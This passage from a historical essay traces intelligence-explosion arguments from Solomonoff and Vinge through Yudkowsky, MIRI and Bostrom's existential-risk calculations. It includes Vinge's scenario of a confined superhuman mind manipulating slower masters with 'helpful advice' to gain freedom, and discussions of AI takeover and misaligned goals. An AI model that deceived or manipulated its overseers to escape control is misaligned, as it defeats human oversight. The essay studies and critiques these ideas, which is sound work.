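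Physical limits on the cost of computing could also delay milestone G. If computing could become at most a thousand times cheaper than at the start, the community would grow to about 34 times its original size before hitting the limit. It would then add a hundred times the original community every year and reach milestone G only about five months late. If computing could become at most ten times cheaper, milestone G would take about a century. Solomonoff identified continued cost reductions as the critical part of his equations. Past reductions had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but for those nobody had yet discovered, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

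The model also leaves out delays. By the time the community is a hundred times its original size, the price of computing is halving every two weeks. Engineers would have to design, build and install new chips in that time, which is hard to believe however clever they are.

After finishing the paper, Solomonoff added that he might have underestimated the cost of a brain's worth of hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. On his assumptions, this would delay the start by about 6 to 13 years. He also thought he had overestimated, by at least as much, the size of machine needed to match the community, because the parts of one large machine would cooperate far better than separate people can. He expected the errors to partly cancel, but he had measured neither.

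Solomonoff worried about a flood of inventions. A community a hundred times larger could produce a century of scientific advances, such as relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs and lasers, in one year. He hoped machines would explain each new technology and predict the results of social policies, and he thought people would be foolish to use a technology that no machine could explain to them. He noted that a public prediction can make itself come true, so a machine might have to choose between a forecast in which many people are hurt and one in which nobody is, and would need "ethical guidelines" to do so. He did not discuss machines that pursued their own aims.

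### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways in which this could happen:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, could wake up as a superhuman entity.
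- Interfaces between people and computers could become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident, but three of the four depend largely on better hardware, so they aren't four independent chances of success. He based his date mainly on the steady improvement of computers. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

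He also reported how uncertain the hardware comparison was. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66.

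Even a perfect hardware forecast would not have justified 2030 as a latest date. Vinge expected the software to be tricky and to need many false starts, so he thought machine intelligence would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The hardware trend can be used to estimate when researchers could begin serious attempts, but not how long those attempts would take.

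Vinge argued by analogy that progress would then accelerate. Natural selection tests solutions in the real world, while people can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster should gain a similar lead over us, and could use their speed to create even more intelligent successors. This gives a reason to expect acceleration but, unlike Solomonoff's equations, no way to calculate how much.

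### Confinement, competition and amplified humans

Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, over several years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

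The prisoner's plan works only if the masters follow the advice. Thinking quickly gives the prisoner time to plan but no extra information about the outside. Masters who accepted only answers they could check would be harder to fool, but they would also get less use out of the prisoner. Vinge similarly argued that building rules into a machine's mind that were strict enough to be safe would leave it clearly less capable than an unrestricted machine, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. This argument is stronger because it applies even if a cautious owner could make confinement work.

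Vinge thought competition would defeat a ban. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He claimed that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. That claim is too strong, because frightened governments would have a common interest in enforcing a ban. Their success would depend on whether they could detect cheating, which he did not discuss. His argument is stronger when a rival can work cheaply and in secret than when the work needs large, conspicuous facilities.

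Vinge preferred research on intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more capable. He thought it was probably an easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, since people already embody solutions to the hardest problems. He proposed entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, building better tools for group work, and connecting computers directly to the brain, and he considered the internet the fastest-moving project of this kind. He had hoped amplification would also be clearly safer, but by the end of the essay he no longer claimed this. An early reader had objected that enhancing individuals would create a sinister elite, and Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that evolved through violent competition.

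### Could anyone see past the singularity?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, to contribute criticism to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and the argument continued for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radically enhancing human beings.

Many of the commentators attacked Vinge's claim that events beyond the singularity are unknowable. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that any mind with human-level powers of thought should be able to understand a higher one in general terms, if slowly. In posts to the list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), the programmer Hal Finney defended a more modest kind of prediction. A butterfly cannot understand a human being, but it flies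 away from large animals, and so successfully predicts their behavior in as much detail as it needs. Similarly, people might use general principles of selection to predict something about their successors without following those successors' thoughts.

Economics supports a similar inference. If several superhuman agents compete for scarce resources, those that waste them will tend to lose out, so competition should determine some of their behaviour, whatever else they want. This argument would not apply to a single dominant machine without real competitors. Finney's butterflies avoid large animals by instinct, but that instinct does not help them detect a pesticide. Similarly, the superhuman behaviour that people could predict might not include the behaviour that would kill them.

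Vinge conceded a good deal in his replies. He restated his claim as saying that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He had chosen the word "singularity" for a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but he thought speculating about superhuman minds was fun, and a matter of life and death if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it. Such speculation can help people influence the change only if some of it has a chance of being right.

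Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted the softer wording and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become incomprehensible over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson interpreted Vinge's argument as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that human progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years though brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate it, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast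 enough for Vinge.

Vinge responded by ranking scenarios by likelihood. He ranked a very abrupt transition, through networks of many small processors, first. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and would not defend his opinions about speed. The complaint was mostly fair, because Vinge had repeated his evolutionary analogy and ranked the scenarios without arguing for the one he put first.

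### What happened to the dates

Dated forecasts about AI had a poor record before Vinge made his. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, quotes a talk from the late 1950s in which Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Good's dates of 1978 and 2000 also passed. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used historical trends to suggest that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half. That forecast could prove too late, but nobody can check it yet.

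The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in March 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, although his wider range runs to 2030. By 2026, AI systems could read and write English and, by Anthropic's count, carried out 26% of the company's research and development. They still fell short of superintelligence, since they failed at some debugging that experienced researchers can do.

Machines have reached Solomonoff's milestone D, largely by learning from examples, which he had said was essential because programming in every nuance of meaning would be too arduous. They have also partly reached C. They did this without a generally accepted theory of problem solving, so B was not the bottleneck he thought it was. They have reached E for some tasks in mathematics and programming but not for others. Hardware does not seem to be holding back F, given Chan and colleagues' estimate of how many expert-level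 copies one developer could run.

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge also suggested that software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each thousandfold increase in hardware would add the same modest amount. He would expect this if programmers kept specifying exactly what large systems do. He thought a singularity was more likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, and if people were describing the most powerful systems in biological terms within ten or fifteen years. He called this guesswork, but the later success of neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming line by line, fits his description of biological methods well.

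Vinge based his date on a hardware trend and an unstated guess about how quickly software would follow, and the guess was too optimistic. The missed date counts against that reasoning, but the feedback loop is a separate claim about what happens once machines do much of the research. Until they do, the absence of a feedback loop is not evidence against the claim. This defence weakens as machines do more of the work. If they did 26% of the research across the whole field while people did as much as before, the total effort would be about 35% larger, and Solomonoff's equation for *x* would predict that computing improves 35% faster.

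Hanson had already suggested that the equation fails for human researchers. On the mailing list, he criticised Yudkowsky's scenario of computers that double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months. Hanson objected that over the previous half-century, hardware doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on hardware, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone did. Yudkowsky replied that he had offered the scenario only to illustrate feedback, and that it ignored machines whose thinking was better as well as faster. That may answer Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky, but Solomonoff's model has no separate term for better thinking, and its date of 2036 depends on the proportionality that Hanson doubted.

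## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute: from building AI to warning of it

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about doubling times on the mailing list of the extropians, a movement that wanted people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. Good, Solomonoff and Vinge had mostly worked alone, whereas the extropians argued about superintelligence with one another by email for years. In 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, but by 2025 he was arguing that building one would kill everyone on Earth.

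### The extropians

The movement's best-known leader was Max More, a British philosopher living in California, who had changed his name from Max O'Connor. He described extropianism to The Observer (1995) as a "rational transhumanism", a way of evolving beyond "the merely human" with brain implants and robot bodies. He expected extropians to live for a very long time and travel into space. According to the Ottawa Citizen (1995), extropians had their own handshake and combined these hopes with the free-market ideas of Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek, and with an interest in nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

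The mailing list brought together several people who later shaped the debate about AI. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, including Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler, Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Membership doesn't show how much each person wrote, but More, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, also remembered Bostrom and Yudkowsky as participants. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces both Bitcoin and the current debate about AI risk back to the mailing list.

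The list was an unlikely source for a warning of human extinction. More told The Observer that environmental activists often deliberately exaggerated their visions of doom. Many members looked forward to the singularity, and some doubted that it would be very dramatic. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas that Finney and colleagues conducted on the list, Damien Sullivan argued that companies were already superhuman intelligences, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that the singularity had either happened or was under way. Mitchell Porter joked that he had discovered what would actually happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. The members did have many scenarios and very little evidence for choosing between them.

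### The doubling series

In November 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky (1996) told the list that he had published an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. It included what he called the interim meaning of life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The original wording is uncertain because the earliest copy that a commenter on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find dates from 2000, after Yudkowsky had revised the essay. But Hanson quoted its central argument in 1998.

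The argument starts from the fact that computers double in speed about every two years while people do the research. If AIs as good as human researchers take over, then after two years they double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on, and so think twice as fast. The next doubling takes two years of their own time but only one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months.

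| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Total time elapsed | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours short of 4 years | 1,024 times |

The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 4 but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The mathematics resembles Solomonoff's, but in Solomonoff's model the community of researchers grows because its budget buys more machines, while in Yudkowsky's the same researchers run faster.

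Leitl (1996) had disputed the two-year doubling in a post to the list hours before Yudkowsky announced his essay. He claimed that computing was already reaching saturation, and that the rate at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. He was wrong about saturation, since computers went on getting much faster, but a machine whose processor doubles in speed while its memory does not will run less than twice as fast.

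The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes 50% more work than the one before, the total time rises from four years to eight. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels out the faster thinking, and speed keeps doubling every two years, as it did under human researchers. Speed therefore becomes infinite in a finite time only if the work required grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling, and nothing in the series shows that it does.

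Finally, the series assumes that all the work speeds up. But each doubling might also require three months in a chip factory, which runs at its usual pace however fast the designers think. The doublings would then take 2.25 years, 1.25 years, nine months and so on, approaching three months each. Computing speed would no longer become infinite in a finite time, but it would eventually increase sixteenfold every year, still far faster progress than people have ever managed.

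Hanson criticized the series in 1998. He asked for figures on hardware researchers and pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930, but doubling times had not shortened to match. In his reply, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that the scenario was not plausible, because he could not justify extending the doubling time indefinitely or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He kept the general claim that once technology can improve intelligence, progress feeds on itself. He later wrote, in a letter he reposted in 2001, that he had only "half-seriously speculated" about infinity.

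He was also confident because, as he told Hanson, "I, personally, think I can do it". He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of something like the Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He never got such a project, so nobody tested the forecast directly. But supercomputers reached the usual estimates of the brain's computing power by about 2011, and nobody produced such an AI in the next five years, although many well-funded people were working on AI.

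### Speed and intelligence

The doubling series describes increasing speed, but a faster mind is not necessarily more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) therefore distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of ideally intelligent agents, asked what each explosion would look like to those inside it and to everyone else.

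He imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, since a conversation still takes as many of their own minutes as before. They could detect the change only by observing our world, which would seem to slow down. If their speed rose to infinity over four of our years, they would live through an endless future in that time without ever feeling that an explosion was taking place.

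Outsiders would see the software society speed up until they could not follow it. They could record it and play it back in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind. Hutter added that an efficient society would compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so outsiders might not recognise the growing intelligence.

If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each thing they observe, which should improve their decisions. Hutter suggested there might be a limit to how much they could do with limited information. He also pointed out that people are more intelligent than dogs without thinking faster.

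Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and no amount of speed will beat it. Hutter used chess to show how a graph can mislead about such a ceiling. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and a program's score *I* rises steadily towards it. If the same progress is plotted as 1/(1 − *I*), it shoots up to infinity, although the program plays the same games. An infinity on a graph of intelligence may therefore come from the choice of scale. Hutter thought it unlikely that people are close to the ceiling, though he could not rule it out.

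Insiders would notice nothing only in a sealed world. AIs doing research on real chips would have to wait for real factories and laboratories, and the waits would seem longer each time their speed doubled. Hutter also considered an outward explosion, in which computers take over more and more matter, and concluded that people would lose the competition for resources. This would happen whether or not anyone could say that intelligence, rather than speed, had exploded.

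### An institute to build AI

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained how to bring about the singularity and said that he intended to spend his life doing so. The central step was to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use its improved abilities to redesign itself again, until it surpassed us. He set a deadline of 2010 but preferred 2005.

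He was in a hurry to build AI because he thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause of human extinction, probably through a war, and that a sufficiently powerful superhuman mind could prevent it. Good had made a similar claim in 1965, when he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

The plan called for volunteers to write the core software in the open, as others had written the Linux operating system. The first product would help programmers find errors, and the savings would attract companies and create an industry. A non-profit institute would start with one or two full-time developers and seek money from Silicon Valley millionaires. Yudkowsky wanted supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or even China. He described the goal as an AI that had improved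 itself enough to "decide what to do next".

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000. Yudkowsky soon dropped the plan for an open project and a new industry because he had come to think a small private team might be able to build the AI on its own. In his next major work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) turned to the AI's goals, asking whether it would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile" and how designers could make it benevolent.

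As Burden and colleagues describe it, Yudkowsky's default scenario was that the first AI to improve itself past human level would gain nearly absolute physical power because it would improve so quickly. The outcome would then depend on how the AI chose to use that power. He proposed giving it the main goal of becoming friendlier and letting it correct its idea of friendliness from experience. But an AI needs some standard for telling a correction from a mistake. If its first idea of friendliness is wrong in certain ways, it may treat the right correction as a mistake.

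### What changed his mind

Yudkowsky later wrote several essays about his early views, in which he calls his former self "Eliezer1997". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he recalls having argued that a superintelligence would be moral. He reasoned that if real moral value exists, a superintelligence will discover it and act accordingly, and if it does not, nothing matters, so a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than any other. He concluded that one should build the machine in either case.

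This leaves out a third possibility, that people have good reason to care what happens to them and a superintelligence does not care. A machine might understand what people mean by "wrong" and have no motive to avoid it. Yudkowsky came to think that a machine could not even discover what is right the way he had imagined, by starting with no values and seeing at once that it ought to think about morality. He explains in *Could Anything Be Right?* that thinking means running some particular computation. The mind must already have a reason to expect better answers from that computation than from a Ouija board, and a mind with no values has no way to choose a computation.

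In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky says that his "folly broke" when he fully understood the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that steers the world towards a narrow set of outcomes. Natural selection is an example. It has produced both eyes and parasites, and nobody expects it to become kinder as it produces more complicated things. If a superintelligence is a very powerful process of this sort, its power does not indicate whether the outcomes it steers towards are good for people. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done.

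These recollections date from years later, and Yudkowsky admits that he is unsure of the order of events or even the year. People who were there had already corrected him once. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) already treats a hostile or indifferent machine as a real possibility, so the change was probably more gradual than a single moment of insight.

Yudkowsky needed no new evidence about computers to reverse his conclusion. He changed his view on step 6 of the argument, that a machine's goals need not be ours. He kept the steps about speed and power, which made his new position more alarming. If a self-improving AI would quickly become all-powerful and was good by nature, more people would die with every year of delay, but if it could have any goal at all, the person who built it first, without knowing how to set its goals, would do the most harm.

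### Choosing the goals

Yudkowsky's next proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), concerned which values to give a powerful AI. Designers would have the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions, which he defined as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. They would not write down a list of moral rules for it. The AI would act only where people's improved wishes agreed.

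Good suggested in 1982 that people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve ethics. Yudkowsky's proposal is more careful, because it ties the answer to what people would want on reflection. But people would still have to trust the machine to work this out correctly. Burden and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky did not say how much agreement would be enough, and that he meant the idea as a design philosophy more than a blueprint.

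In 2008 Yudkowsky contributed a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, to an academic book on global catastrophes. He warned against imagining an AI as a kind of person. He also distinguished philosophical failure, in which designers give the machine the wrong goal, from technical failure, in which they choose a good goal but the machine does not end up with it.

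Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on their photographs but failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He then considered a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and to value what they recognised. Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful machine trained this way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

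Yudkowsky admitted in a note that he could find no first-hand report of the tank story and that it might never have happened. Hibbard objected that the analogy did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. Such a system acts and receives rewards, so its trainers can keep correcting it, while the network in the story learned from a fixed set of photographs. The objection is reasonable as long as the system remains weak enough for people to correct, but Yudkowsky was worried about a system that behaves well until it becomes too powerful to correct.

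The chapter also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, each neutron led on average to about 1.0006 more, and the reaction would have died out if that number had been slightly below one. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI's progress might similarly depend on whether each improvement led to slightly more or slightly less than one further improvement. He and Hanson debated the point at length that year and later published their exchanges as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2013 paper.

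By about 2010 the institute's new purpose was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when the institute had stopped trying to build AI itself. It later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky also stopped using the word "singularity", and wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law, the hardware trend on which he had based his doubling series.

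### From research to a campaign

For some years MIRI mainly did mathematical research on how to make an advanced AI safe. As AI companies advanced much faster than this research, MIRI's leaders lost hope of finishing it in time. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or armies. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research.

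Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general audience. They argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's will have goals foreign to ours and will use the planet to pursue them, and they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one. In 1999, by contrast, Yudkowsky wanted politicians to stay out of the way and hoped that television would ignore the subject.

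The book adds to Yudkowsky's earlier case for step 6. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had assumed that designers would decide how the machine's goals worked. Companies now grow their systems by training neural networks, and The Spectator reports the book's argument as "You don't get what you train for." Researchers can partly test this claim by training a system and observing what it does. But good behaviour in a system that people can still correct would not prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong, because their prediction is about a system that people cannot correct.

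The Spectator's account also retains the old argument from speed. A transistor can switch a billion times a second and a synapse can fire at most a hundred times, a ratio of ten million. The account concludes more modestly that a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month, a ratio of 12,000. Hutter's distinction still applies, because a month of experiments would not give the machine a thousand years' worth of results to think about.

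### The transhumanist origins

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, criticise this whole line of thought in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and inspired the attempt to build AI with general human abilities. They also argue that people who fear superintelligence share the ideology of those racing to build it. They would prefer engineers to build systems with a definite purpose, which others can test.

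The history of the extropian list supports part of this. Yudkowsky learned and debated these ideas among people who hoped for robot bodies and very long lives, and his institute began as an attempt to build AI. But the idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the movement. Good described it at IBM in 1958 while discussing neural networks.

Yudkowsky had already answered a similar criticism in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, published as *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Horgan had called the singularity an escapist fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky told him, "you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." He said that if somebody builds an AI that can improve itself, either each improvement will make larger ones possible or the process will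 fizzle out. In his view, the result depends on facts about algorithms, and some people would be escapist in either case.

He was right that the origin of an argument does not settle whether it is sound. But where one of the seven steps rests on judgement instead of proof, readers tend to rely on how many thoughtful people accept it. If a community attracts people who already long for superintelligence, their agreement that it is coming is weaker evidence than agreement among people who don't.

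The criticism is more useful for explaining which questions people asked. *The Plan to Singularity* opens by assuming that the reader already knows why a singularity is desirable. Yudkowsky then considers how to build the AI, pay for it and avoid opposition. He includes truck drivers who have lost their jobs among the groups whose reactions supporters need to worry about. He called the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out "somewhat moot" because everyone would find out eventually, but finding out would not give people a say in the decision.

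The community's values may also help explain why Yudkowsky took so long to doubt that a superintelligence would be good. During the 1998 debate he wrote a parody in biblical style, in which each participant sees the singularity according to his own profession and prejudices. He included himself: "because he loved intelligence, he exalted the Singularity above all other things." Someone who values intelligence that highly is likely to assume that more of it brings more goodness, and few people on the list had much reason to challenge him. Yet the community's expectation of superintelligence eventually led him to ask what such a machine would want. Most AI researchers of the time did not expect to see one, so they had little reason to ask.

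## Nick Bostrom and the argument from existential risk

Yudkowsky focused on what goals a superintelligence would have. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who was also a member of the extropians mailing list, asked how much humanity would lose if those goals were wrong. He included in that loss everyone who might otherwise have lived in the future.

### A category for the worst outcomes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local but terminal for the people it destroys, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. He called a danger "existential" if it is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

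Bostrom thought existential risks needed separate treatment because people usually learn to manage a hazard by suffering from it and adjusting, which is impossible if a disaster leaves no survivors. He complained that scholars had neglected the subject and had written more about the dung fly than about these risks.

In the paper, Bostrom listed eleven ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly in order of probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. The first three were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. As an example of the fourth, he imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis.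 He also listed a flawed superintelligence among the ways an advanced civilization might arise but achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He called this figure a subjective opinion and did not calculate it.

He also counted superintelligence among the remedies. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that getting it early would reduce other risks, for instance by speeding up defences against nanotechnology. This is a good argument if the danger from superintelligence stays the same however long people wait, but it leaves out the possibility that waiting would give researchers time to make the machine safer.

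*Calamity Theory*, in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, objects that Bostrom's threshold for existential disaster is far too high because it excludes planetary violence that humanity survives. Bostrom had said that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. But he also proposed maximizing the probability of avoiding existential disaster as a rule of thumb, and anyone who follows it will usually give survivable horrors lower priority.

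Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes even a peaceful world that gave up technological progress for good, because he measured humanity's potential by its chance of becoming "posthuman", with far greater abilities and much longer lives. People can agree that extinction would be terrible without agreeing that such a world would be a disaster.

### The arithmetic of delay

Good argued in 1970 that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine deserved attention because the consequences would be so large. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to quantify those consequences. He estimated how many people could be supported by the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He made one estimate for simulated minds running on computers and a more cautious one for biological people.

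| | Simulated minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People each star could support | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The figure of 10²⁵ comes from dividing the computing power that a star could supply, 10⁴² operations per second, by the 10¹⁷ that a human brain might use. If each life lasts about a century, then one full population is lost for every century in which nobody settles these stars. Dividing that population by the three billion or so seconds in a century gives the last row. Even on the cautious estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay.

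Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favor speed. If a settled future would last a billion years and its value builds up steadily, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that value. Extinction would lose all of it, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about as much as avoiding the delay.

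The exact figure depends on the chance of success. Let *p* be the probability that people reach this future and *T* its length. Its expected value is proportional to *pT*. If a delay of *D* years raises the probability by 0.01, the new value is (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *D*), and the two are equal when

*D* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01)

With Bostrom's 25% risk, *p* is 0.75, and the break-even delay is about 13 million years. He concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority.

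The 13 million years is a rate of exchange between speed and safety, not a proposal to wait that long. On this way of counting, speed has almost no value of its own. If other dangers carried a risk of only 0.1% per century, an actual delay would cancel the one-point gain in about 13 centuries. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from expanding into space late, but later authors often use it for the loss from never expanding.

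### Objections to the long horizon

The calculation gives a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today. Economists often discount later benefits, and a discount rate of 1% a year reduces the break-even delay from 13 million years to 16 months. Bostrom wrote that the waste would still be enormous with some discounting, but the rates economists ordinarily use are far too high for his conclusion to hold. Utilitarians reply that a death does not matter less because it happens later. At 1% a year, one death now would count for as much as about 150 deaths five centuries from now, which is hard to defend.

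Other critics deny that anyone has a duty to bring people into existence. On a person-affecting view, an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist have not missed anything. Counting the future people who do exist hardly changes the result, because almost any large policy alters who meets whom and when they have children. A different policy would therefore have produced different people instead of making the same people better off. The calculation then excludes the 10²⁹ lives per second. Bostrom accepted that this view leads to different advice and worked out what it would be.

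The size of the numbers creates a problem for the argument. On the cautious estimate, a billion years of settlement would contain 10³⁰ lives. A project with one chance in 10²⁰ of securing that future would save ten billion lives in expectation, so someone who maximizes expected value should prefer it to a project guaranteed to save everyone now alive. Most people would take this as a reason to distrust the method. Bostrom invited the objection by writing that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. A better defense is that the probabilities are not tiny, and Bostrom himself estimated the total risk at 25% or more. But one person's work may still change that total by only a minute amount.

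The philosopher David Thorstad has used high estimates of risk against the argument. Suppose that every century, including all the later ones, carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect to survive for four more centuries:

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

If existential risk is a constant 20% per century, eliminating this century's risk raises humanity's expected future from four centuries to five. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds only five years. Eliminating this century's risk adds one century whatever the constant risk is. At 1% per century, for example, the expected future rises from 99 centuries to 100.

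The stakes are astronomical only if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell after this century to one in a million per century, the same one-point cut would add a million years to humanity's expected future. Bostrom's supporters suggest that space settlement or a well-designed superintelligence could lower the risk that far. That may be right, but it is a further prediction about technology, and it fits awkwardly with their worry that new technology keeps creating new dangers.

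### Counting only people now alive

These objections barely affect a simpler argument. About eight billion people are alive. A 10% chance that all of them will be killed amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Reducing the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, more than the roughly 62 million people who die each year from all causes. A programme that did this for a trillion dollars would spend $12,500 per expected life saved, while safety regulators in rich countries accept costs in the millions of dollars per life.

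Bostrom made a more modest version of this argument in 2003. Sudden extinction would shorten the lives of people then alive by about 40 years on average. He placed this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and thought that someone who cared only about existing people should regard existential risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

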